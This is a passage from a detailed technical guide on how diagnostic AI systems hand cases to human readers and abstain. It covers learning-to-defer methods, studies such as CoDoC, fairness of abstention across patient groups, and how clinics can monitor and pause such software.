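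Under Dutch guidance from 2025, reviewers must consider relevant factors beyond the data that the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A doctor who sees only the same four retinal pictures and the software's result cannot do this, so the clinic would also have to provide the patient's symptoms, eyesight and medical history.

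The British regulator lets employers either make each review meaningful or treat the decisions as automated and apply the required legal safeguards. A clinic could make the same choice for each type of result. Until it has tested its reviewers, it should report two autonomous decision rates, one counting every approval as a real review and one counting approvals of a displayed result as the software's own decisions. In the hypothetical office, the rates would be 17% and 95%.

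## Training a system to decide when to defer

A confidence gate hands over a case when the software's answer is uncertain, regardless of who will receive it. The handover only helps if that person is more likely to be right than the software, and in the Serengeti experiment people also struggled with the deferred cases. Learning to defer adds an estimate of the reader's accuracy on each case, so the system hands over cases where the reader would probably do better than the software.

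### Comparing the software with the reader

For each patient, the system estimates the probability that its own answer is right and the probability that the reader's answer would be. It should defer when:

P(reader right) − P(software right) > t

Here, t is the penalty for using the reader's time, as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) accounts for time similarly, by adding a fixed penalty for every deferral to the penalty for the reader's errors.

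Suppose the clinic described earlier, which screens 200 patients a day and has time to review 40 cases, sees three groups of patients. The table compares a confidence threshold of 0.80 with the rule above at t = 0.05.

| Patients | Software right | Reader right | Threshold of 0.80 | Comparison with the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Defers | Keeps |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.97 | Keeps | Defers |
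| 120 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Keeps | Keeps |
| Expected wrong answers a day | | | 22.4 | 15.6 |

The threshold defers the patients at 0.70 to the reader, who is wrong about 40% of them, while the software is wrong about 30%. It leaves the patients at 0.90 to the software, which makes about four errors a day on them where the reader would make about one. Both rules use all 40 readings and give an autonomous decision rate of 80%, but the threshold leads to more errors than the 18.4 a day the software would make with no readers.

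If the penalty for a reading were more than 7% of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, the system would also keep the patients at 0.90. This version of the rule counts all errors equally, but a clinic can give missed disease more weight, as in Chow's rule.

### From a fixed penalty to a joint loss

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer". It proved that rejection with a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule, is a special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected loss is the same on every input. In its medical example, software that is poor at recognising melanoma without pigment would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but it should answer if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

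The researchers tested the idea with simulated decision-makers. In one test, a model used health insurance records to predict whether patients had other serious illnesses, and was wrong 21% of the time. The simulated doctor, a separate model with extra information, was wrong 16% of the time. The researchers then made the doctor unreliable for men by reversing 30% of its answers about them. A system trained to defer learned to defer women's cases to the doctor more often than men's. A simpler version, which only set two cut-offs on an existing score, could not adapt because it had no access to the patient's other data.

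Training such a system is difficult because the number of errors changes in jumps. A small adjustment to a neural network usually changes no decisions at all, so the training procedure cannot tell which direction is better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the error count with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Their network has one output for each diagnosis and an extra one for "defer", and it converts these outputs into shares that add up to 100%. For each training case, the loss is:

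−log(share of the correct diagnosis) − [1 if the reader was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer")

The first term rewards the network for favouring the correct diagnosis. The second rewards it for favouring "defer", but only on cases the reader got right. Over many similar patients, the best shares are the probability of each diagnosis and the reader's probability of being right, all divided by their sum. For a test with two possible results, the two disputed groups in the clinic example give:

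| | More likely diagnosis | Less likely diagnosis | "Defer" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software 0.70, reader 0.60 | 43.75% | 18.75% | 37.5% | Answer |
| Software 0.90, reader 0.97 | 45.7% | 5.1% | 49.2% | Defer |

When time carries no penalty, the largest share always matches the comparison rule. Mozannar and Sontag call this consistency. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule, minimising the surrogate loss also gives the best possible deferral decisions.

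A simpler method trains one model to diagnose and another to predict whether the reader will be right, then compares the two models' confidence. Both this method and their joint method are consistent, but the joint method does better when data are scarce. On 2,000 photographs of everyday objects, with a simulated expert who knew only five of the ten categories, the joint method was right 70.1% of the time and the separate models 62.3%.

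Mozannar and Sontag also used real people's answers to similar photographs. The average person was right 95.2% of the time:

| | Overall accuracy | Share answered by the model | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint method | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |
| Separate models | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |

The joint method was more accurate but left people with more than twice as much work. A clinic with few readers might reasonably prefer the separate models, which were about as accurate as the average person.

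Joint training also lets the model trade accuracy on cases that the reader handles well for accuracy on the rest. This makes good use of a small model, but it could be a problem at night or during a strike, when no reader is available to take the cases that the model handles poorly.

### Leaving an approved model unchanged

The joint method changes the diagnostic model itself. The manufacturer of a regulated device would then have to show again that the model works, and a hospital that buys the software usually cannot modify it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the diagnostic AI as a "locked model" and trains only a small second model, which decides whether to use the first model's answer. Researchers call this a two-stage method. A hospital could retrain the second model for its own readers without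 changing the approved one. But a regulator might well want evidence about the second model too, since it determines which patients a clinician sees.

Their system, CoDoC, was developed mainly at Google and DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023. CoDoC sees only the AI's score for an image. Its training has four steps:

1. Collect past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's decision and a confirmed diagnosis.
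2. Estimate how often the clinician was right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease.
3. Smooth these estimates, so that a few unusual cases do not determine the rule.
4. Choose how to weigh sensitivity against specificity, then defer at every score where the clinician does better than the AI on that measure.

Smoothing matters because diseased patients are rare in screening. The British training set had 12,169 mammograms but only 243 cancers. With so few cancers, many pairs of cut-offs look equally good on past cases, and some will work badly on new cases.

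The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers usually assess each mammogram, and a third may arbitrate between them.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
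| CoDoC with one reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The best-known result compares the last row of the table with ordinary double reading. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives with no loss of sensitivity, and 66% less work for clinicians. The reduction in false positives calculated from the table's specificities is somewhat smaller, about a fifth.

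With one reader, CoDoC deferred 34% of cases when set for sensitivity and 15% when set for specificity. The same AI, with the same women and readers, would therefore have decided 66% or 85% of cases on its own, depending on the router's setting. This supports the claim that autonomy is a property of the workflow, at least in a simulation.

The gains also come with more false alarms, which the summary figures do not make clear. The study accepted a specificity up to five percentage points lower as "non-inferior". Per 1,000 women, the one-reader setting for sensitivity would find about one more cancer than the AI alone but cause about 21 more false alarms.

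In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have helped significantly. A clinic can run the same check on its own past cases before buying a deferral system.

All these results are retrospective. The clinicians had read the images years earlier, in the ordinary mix of cases, and nobody told them that an AI had deferred. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical". Since clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment left more patients untreated after a deferral, the historical readings may overstate how well CoDoC would work in practice.

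### Deferring with or without the AI's opinion

Most research on learning to defer uses simulated human decisions. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead uses real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI assistance. For each possible finding, its router can accept the AI's answer, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist who can see the AI's answer.

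They repeated the test on two larger collections of X-rays, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. These have real unaided readings, but the researchers had to simulate the AI's answers and the assisted readings. The table shows the best accuracy for each approach:

| | Real readings (324 X-rays) | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
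| Radiologist with AI | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary learning to defer | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Deferral with guidance | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On the real readings, ordinary learning to defer did no better than the AI alone, while the third option added more than five points. A plain neural network also routed cases better than one trained with a formal surrogate loss, whose theoretical consistency helped little with so few images.

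The router reached 97.5% accuracy when given only the name of the finding, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and adding the image did not improve this. A router given only the name must make the same choice for that finding on every X-ray, so a printed list of the 14 findings, with the best option for each, would do the same job. Radiologists could read such a list and object to it.

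However, the list would let the AI handle few patients alone. The best router deferred 38.2% of its decisions, or about five findings in 14. If it deferred the same findings every time, a radiologist would have to review every X-ray, and the autonomous decision rate would be zero. Even if the deferred findings varied at random, only about one X-ray in 850 would need no radiologist.

The size of the gain needs confirmation. Up to ten radiologists read each image, and the group varied from image to image, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into one artificial expert instead of testing deferral to individual radiologists. They suggest that ordinary deferral failed because the router overfitted the small dataset, a problem that could also affect the new method. They report only accuracy, so the study does not show whether the router missed fewer cases of disease.

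### Readers who get tired

The comparison rule assumes that the reader performs as well at the end of a workday as at the start. Two methods from 2026 drop this assumption.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) gives the router a running count of the cases the reader has already judged. Each deferral tires the reader slightly, so it may be better to save the reader for a harder case later. The system, FALCON, learns when to do this by trial and error on simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images. The clinic sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for the reader, and training penalises the router for going outside these limits.

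The researchers compared FALCON with four older methods. The table shows the results on everyday photographs, with accuracy averaged over all possible divisions of work between AI and reader:

| Simulated reader | Best older method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Tires gradually | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% | 67.4% | 72.4% |

FALCON helps more when the reader tires faster. Zhang and colleagues found that sharing the work with a steady, accurate reader was no better than giving it all to the stronger party. The gains were also smaller on biological images, from 83.2% to 84.1% for colon tissue samples and from 84.6% to 86.1% for microscope images of mouse bone.

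In an older study of mammogram reading, radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive cases. FALCON still outperformed the other methods when a simulated reader of the colon images tired in this way. But the simulation treated every case as equally tiring and allowed no recovery within a session, and it involved no real readers.

### Readers whose accuracy drifts

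Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, do not assume any particular pattern of decline in expert accuracy. Accuracy can change quickly even among specialists. The paper cites a workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

They built two routers. One has a separate deferral output for each point in the working day, so its deferrals can vary with the time. The other also tracks whether the reader's recent answers were right. They trained both on the 224,316 chest X-rays in CheXpert, with a simulated reader whose accuracy varied with the working week of trainee radiologists. The baseline router was trained separately for each weekday, without information about the time of day.

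The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the system ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it:

| | Baseline | Timetable | Timetable and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| General radiology | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |

Memory added little in a test on everyday photographs, where withholding all feedback about the reader's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the reader's performance suddenly fell below the level expected from the timetable.

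A hospital would probably see smaller gains, because the researchers exaggerated the decline in the X-ray test to make the methods easier to compare. The evidence from the photograph test was firmer because Mou and colleagues could replay 200 actual answers from each of three people. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Either approach makes the software's effective autonomy vary by the hour. As the radiologist tires, the software takes more cases, so a patient scanned late in the afternoon is more likely to get a result that no clinician has checked. This may be safer for that patient, but only if the software is better than a tired radiologist. A clinic should report its autonomous decision rate by time of day as well as overall.

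### Obstacles in an ordinary clinic

Training a router requires past cases that record the software's answer, a reader's independent answer and the true diagnosis. Few clinics have many such cases. A clinic needs roughly 190 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a reader who is right 97% of the time and software that is right 90% of the time. To compare how often each misses disease, all 190 must be patients who have the disease. At 10% prevalence, that means about 1,900 patients for each type of case the router should treat differently.

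Mozannar and Sontag partly solve this by training a model on the cases that people have read, then using it to predict where they would have been wrong on the others. In their test with real people's answers, 5,000 images had a human answer and 50,000 did not. The predictions can only be as good as the sample, and a mistake about the reader affects every case the router handles.

The shortage gets worse once the router is in use, because readers see only the deferred cases. If the router wrongly rates a reader as poor at some type of case, it stops sending that reader those cases, so no new data can correct the rating. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. The random audits described earlier could serve this purpose if the auditor records a diagnosis before seeing the software's result. Feedback can also be very slow. In the English mammogram study, it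 took 39 months to establish who had cancer.

When staff rotate, a router trained on one radiologist's readings may be inaccurate for the next. Training it on everyone's readings produces an average that fits nobody exactly. Some newer methods estimate an unfamiliar reader's skill from a few sample answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, two such methods were no better than the simplest older method on either set of biological images. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses pools of readers that change over time. Tracking individuals also creates a record of each clinician's errors, which an employer could use for discipline. Mou and colleagues recommend using such records only for deferral.

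Limits on capacity are easier to handle. A clinic with time for 40 readings can rank the day's cases by how much the reader is likely to improve on the software, then send the top 40. This has the same effect as raising t until the queue fits. If several readers share the work, the router also needs limits for each reader, or it may send nearly everything to the best one. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which defers parts of an image when outlining organs, penalises the router if any of three experts gets less than 5% of the work or more than a set maximum of 25% to 35%.

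Clinicians also need to be able to check the rule. CoDoC's rule can be printed as a few score ranges, such as "between 0.2 and 0.6", which clinicians can understand. They can't check a comparison between two estimates hidden inside a neural network. If the network decides a case itself because its estimate of the local radiologist's reliability is low, neither the patient nor the radiologist is likely to learn the reason.

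### When a fixed threshold is enough

A fixed threshold needs no human readings, doesn't depend on who is on duty and fits in one line of a protocol. Madras and colleagues' proof implies that it is also the best possible rule if the human reader is about equally accurate on every type of case. A clinic should therefore have a specific reason to use anything more complicated.

The best reason to train a system to decide when to defer is that the human reader and the software have different strengths that can be identified in advance. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that, in liver disease, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring. A system that chose between them reduced the number of radiologist assessments by 74% to 92%.

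The software's uncertainty remains useful even when the software is trained to decide when to defer. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, compared learned deferral with and without a measure of uncertainty. The two versions diagnosed fluid around the lungs equally well when the one without the measure deferred 69% of patients and the one with it deferred 36%.

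Learned deferral is most likely to justify its complexity in a large programme with stable staff, many double-read cases and confirmed diagnoses. A smaller clinic can get part of the benefit from a threshold with a short list of exceptions, such as "always send suspected fractures to the radiologist" or "send fewer cases after four o'clock". The 2026 results on guidance and drift suggest that such lists could provide much of the benefit, although nobody has tested them in a clinic.

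Before adopting a learned rule, the clinic should compare it with the best fixed threshold at the same number of deferrals, since a rule that defers more cases may look better only because people do more of the work. The rule's benefit also depends on the readers' accuracy after a deferral, which is assumed to be 97% in the example of 200 patients. If it is only 88%, the clinic will have 19.2 wrong answers a day, more than the 18.4 it would have if the software decided every case.

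## Checking the routing across patient groups and over time

A clinic's thresholds and fallback paths can work well on average but poorly for some groups of patients. An overall abstention rate of 5% could mean that 5% of patients in every group get no result, or that nearly all the patients without a result are older people with cataracts. The rate can also change after launch, even if the clinic changes no settings.

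### How abstaining can widen a gap in accuracy

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that letting models abstain when they are unsure can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. They tested models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the lowest-accuracy group rose more slowly, went up and down, or fell.

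In one collection of 156,848 chest X-rays, the model's task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. The model can also assign high confidence to these wrong answers, and a confidence gate then lets them through.

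In this hypothetical example, software reads 1,000 X-rays and withholds its least confident answers:

| | Fluid but no tube (100) | Everyone else (900) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right if it answers every case | 45 (45%) | 810 (90%) | 855 (85.5%) |
| Answers withheld | 40 | 150 | 190 |
| Right among the remaining answers | 26 of 60 (43%) | 720 of 750 (96%) | 746 of 810 (92.1%) |

Average accuracy rises by more than six points, but the gap between the two groups grows from 45 to 53 points. The patients with fluid but no tube are a tenth of the total and account for a fifth of the abstentions.

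Abstaining still cuts the number of wrong answers in this group from 55 to 34. Whether the group is better off depends on what happens to the 40 people whose answers the software withheld. If a radiologist reads their X-rays promptly, most of them should get the right diagnosis. If nobody does, they avoid 21 wrong answers but also lose 19 right ones. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only among the answered cases and left the downsides of abstention to later research.

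They explain the pattern using each answer's margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Raising the confidence threshold removes the answers with margins closest to zero. If a group's margins follow a symmetrical, roughly bell-shaped curve, abstaining raises the group's accuracy when it starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below. In the real chest X-rays, accuracy for the worst group started above 50%, but the model made so many confident errors in that group that accuracy rose at first and then fell.

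Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained models to do as well as possible on whichever group had the highest error, abstaining improved accuracy in every group. This training requires knowing each training patient's group, so a clinic can't do it alone. But the clinic can ask the manufacturer for accuracy by group with the confidence gate switched off, because a large gap between groups is likely to grow once the gate is on.

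Checking the routing only across broad patient groups may not be enough. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers usually assess the fairness of abstention this way, which can hide differences between smaller groups. Unequal routing is likely to arise in these smaller groups, because models tend to be least certain about people who are rare in the training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) therefore calls handing uncertain cases to humans "far from a neutral fix".

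### Who goes without a result

Few studies report abstention by group. *Retinograd-AI* (Naik, Al-Khuzaei and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest sets of figures, from a quality gate run at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on 136,631 retinal images of people with inherited eye diseases.

| Group | Images rejected |
|---|---|
| Aged up to 15 | 61% |
| Aged 30 to 50 | 18% |
| Aged over 70 | 21% |
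| Asian patients | 32% |
| Black patients | 26% |
| White patients | 20% |
| Disease caused by the gene *RDH12* | 73% |
| Disease caused by the gene *PRPH2* | 7% |

The ethnic groups may also differ in age and in the genes involved, so these figures do not show that ethnicity caused the difference. The last two rows suggest that the disease itself can make an image unreadable, in which case a quality gate rejects images from some of the sickest patients. The age pattern differs from that in diabetic screening, where older people are the most likely to go without a result. A clinic therefore has to measure its own patient groups instead of assuming which one will do worst.

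In the Liberian programme described earlier, human graders could not read either eye in 35% of the people with known diabetes (28 of 80), who most needed the test, compared with 10% of the others. The people with diabetes were older on average, which may explain part of the difference. Staff took the pictures without using eye drops. According to *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, the researchers had already excluded 232 people whose eyes they could not photograph adequately, mostly because of dense cataracts. Including them raises the share of all participants without a readable eye from 12% to 25%.

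Some patients go without a result because of a rule in the software. IDx-DR needs two pictures of each eye, which is a problem for patients with only one eye. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, IDx-DR could not analyse 7.8% of patients because pictures were missing, compared with 5.7% for RetCAD, which accepts a single eye. In an Oslo pilot study of EyeArt, one ungradable eye left the whole patient without a result. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* reports that the team avoided this by uploading the same pictures for both eyes. In routine use, this workaround would hide the abstention and make it look as if the software had examined both eyes.

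There is even less evidence on skin tone. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review of skin examination with a magnifying lens, found that studies rarely report accuracy or diagnostic failure separately by skin tone, so we cannot tell from them whether skin cancer software abstains more often on darker skin.

Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that the eight systems in their London study performed equitably across population subgroups. But because the study counted visits without a result as flagged, two groups could have equal sensitivity even if one received no result much more often.

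Equal abstention rates can also mislead. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested software called RetinaLyze in ten Danish practices. The software can report "insufficient image quality" but never did, so its abstention rate was zero in every group. Human checkers judged 18.6% of the images ungradable. Patients with ungradable images were 62.7 years old on average, compared with 59.3 for everyone in the study, so older patients were probably getting more of the unreliable answers.

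### When a higher abstention rate protects a group

A higher abstention rate helps a group if the withheld answers would often have been wrong and the patients soon get a proper examination. Otherwise, it mostly delays their care.

Consider the people in a group who have the disease but get no result. Let A be the share of them who attend an eye examination. If the software had answered instead, it would have detected the disease in a share S of them, and a share B of those would have attended. If the examination always finds the disease, abstaining finds more of it when:

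A > S × B

In Pittsburgh, about 25% of patients without a result attended within six months, compared with 42% of those told that they had vision-threatening retinopathy. At these rates, abstaining finds more disease only if the software would have detected less than 59% of it in the rejected pictures. If the clinic examines every patient without a result on the same day, abstaining always finds at least as much. Whether a quality gate protects patients or delays their care therefore depends partly on the clinic's follow-up.

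S is hard to measure, but software seems to perform worse on rejected images. Only four of the ungradable images in Krogh and colleagues' comparison came from eyes with retinopathy, and the software detected it in two. Naik and colleagues tested software that lists the five genes most likely to have caused a patient's disease. The right gene was on the list for 69% of the images that passed the quality gate and 34% of those that failed.

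A delay can also harm some groups more than others. *A simple score-based strategy to improve equity* used English screening records to simulate moving people with two clear results in a row from yearly to two-yearly screening. The longer wait left people of some ethnicities at higher risk of a late diagnosis of sight-threatening retinopathy. A clinic that books a repeat visit after every abstention should therefore check how long each group waits, even if the policy is the same for all.

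### Why the rate changes after launch

A new camera can change the abstention rate immediately. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a cheaper handheld camera whose pictures have lower contrast and show less of the retina. The developers had to adapt their software to it, then tested the new version on 626 people before claiming similar accuracy. Staff changes also matter, since the German student's failure rate rose after a long break from the camera.

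The rate can also rise because the mix of patients changes. At the Mayo Clinic, 38% of patients under 70 and 69% of older patients got no result without eye drops. If the share of older patients in such a clinic grew from 20% to 40%, the overall abstention rate would rise from 44% to 50%, even though the rate within each age group stayed the same. Comparing rates within each age group keeps the clinic from wrongly blaming the camera or the staff.

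Small offices will notice changes slowly. The hypothetical office that screens 1,000 people a year sees about 83 a month, and about four of them get no result. An alarm set at 11 a month would almost never go off by chance, but if the true abstention rate doubled to 10%, it would go off in only about one month in five. The office would do better to keep a running total or pool its figures with other offices.

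The 2022 clearance of IDx-DR shows how a software update can change autonomy without a change of label. The new version had the same intended use, camera and three possible results as the old one. The company tested sensitivity, specificity and coverage as joint main measures, and Innolitics gives the coverage at two stages:

| | Old version | New version | Per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
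| First pictures, no eye drops | 62.7% | 64.9% | 224 more results |
| After all attempts, with drops if needed | 96.4% | 95.2% | 118 fewer results |

Based on these figures, the update would raise the autonomous decision rate for an office that takes one set of pictures without drops, but lower it for an office that follows the full protocol.

The fall in coverage may be smaller in practice. The old version checked the quality of the trial pictures as staff took them, and staff stopped once it accepted a set. If the new version rejected that set in this test, the patient counted as having no result, whereas staff in a real office could have tried again. The test fairly compares the two quality gates on the same pictures, but it does not measure the new version's coverage in use.

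Some updates get less testing than this. The FDA cleared an earlier one based on software checks and a usability study, with no clinical data, according to Innolitics (2021). Before an update, a clinic should ask the manufacturer to run both versions on the clinic's recent pictures, including those that staff retook, and compare the abstention rates by group. The clinic should also record which version produced each result. IDx-DR has displayed the version on the office's screen since the 2022 update.

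### What researchers and manufacturers have to report

Researchers who publish a study of diagnostic accuracy should follow STARD, a reporting guideline available from the EQUATOR Network. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended it to AI with 36 co-authors, adding or changing 18 items. The new version asks researchers to state:

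- how they handled indeterminate results and missing data
- how many participants they had at each stage, in a diagram
- any analysis of errors, bias and fairness
- whether the software's outputs are stored and open to audit

The STARD-AI guideline calls for reporting a fairness analysis only "if undertaken", so a study can comply without doing one. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, completed by one research team, gives page references for indeterminate results and missing data but leaves the entries on fairness and stored outputs blank.

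Published studies often leave out ungradable images or don't explain how they were handled. A 2025 meta-analysis of EyeArt pooled 17 studies with 162,695 examinations and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%. But the studies had no common definition of an ungradable image and often did not explain what the software did with one, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system*. The researchers thought this had probably contributed to the wide variation in specificity. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites another review in which nearly 31 studies had left ungradable images out of their results.

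Abstention rates from different studies are hard to compare without a common definition. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* lists ungradable rates from 3% to 24% across several deployments. In another deployment, the software rejected 36% of the images, while an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. A useful report should therefore state the number of patients without a result, the number of attempts, who judged the quality and what happened next.

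In the United States, the main duties fall on the manufacturer. The FDA's special controls for retinal diagnostic software, which Innolitics reproduces, require the operator training described earlier, tests under the expected conditions of use, and a protocol that defines which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For IDx-DR, such a change requires a new submission to the FDA.

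The controls set no minimum coverage and do not require clinics to count abstentions. For its own usability test, the manufacturer of IDx-DR set a target that newly trained operators get four adequate pictures from at least 80% of people who completed the full protocol. A clinic that uses the same protocol could adopt this target as a minimum for launch.

A European CE mark doesn't show how well a system performs either. All eight systems in the London study had one, but their miss rates were very different. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* likewise warns that clearance does not necessarily make a system ready for real-world use. British and European clinics should ask the manufacturer for the current certificate, the exact intended use and the plan for monitoring the device after sale. They must also meet the data protection rules on automated decisions described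 earlier.

### What the clinic should measure

Before launch, the clinic can run the software for a few weeks while clinicians still make every decision. This trial gives the clinic an abstention rate for each patient group and a set of images for testing the quality gate. It also shows how many patients will need the fallback path, so the clinic can check that it has enough appointments or readers.

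After launch, it should track six measures. The triggers below are suggested starting points, not regulatory limits.

| Measure | Fault it can reveal | Who is responsible | When to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate by site and patient group | A poor camera, untrained staff or a gate that shuts out one group; a sudden fall may mean a weaker gate | Screening manager | The rate leaves its expected range and nobody can explain why |
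| Attempts per result | Staff retake pictures until a poor one passes | Lead camera operator | An audit finds more misses among results from later attempts |
| Time from abstention to the next step | A queue that nobody is clearing | Referral coordinator | Any patient passes the clinic's time limit without an appointment |
| Completed follow-up by group | Referrals that exist only in the records | Referral coordinator | Fewer than half of a group attend within three months |
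| Disease found among abstentions | The sickest patients are going without a result | Lead eye doctor | A patient loses sight, or nearly does, while waiting |
| Misses among closed cases | The software is clearing people who have the disease | Lead eye doctor, with the manufacturer | Misses reach the limit the clinic set for its audit |

The measures need to be read together. A falling abstention rate is a good sign if images have improved, but not if attempts per result and missed cases are rising. Any figure for disease found among abstentions should be reported with the attendance rate, because the patients who never attended may be sicker or healthier than those who did.

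Rates for small groups are imprecise. If three of 50 patients in a group get no result, the rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 17%. The clinic should combine several months or sites before it concludes that a group is doing worse, or that it isn't. Even a large programme has this problem at individual sites. Brant and colleagues checked a sample from 45 Indian sites, with only about 100 pictures per site. With a rejection rate of about 20%, chance alone could move a site's figure by eight points in either direction.

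The right response depends on the fault. If the fault is in the software or the images, the software should stop issuing results on its own, at least for the affected site or group, and clinicians should read those cases. If patients are not getting follow-up, stopping the software could make this worse by adding more people to the same queue. The clinic should instead change the fallback path, for example by having someone read rejected images before the patient leaves.

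One named person should have the authority to order a pause, preferably a clinician whose targets do not depend on how many cases the software closes. That person also needs a list of readers who can take over, because a pause at the office with 1,000 patients a year would add about 20 readings a week. Before the software resumes, the clinic should repeat its pre-launch checks and contact any patients whose results the fault may have affected.
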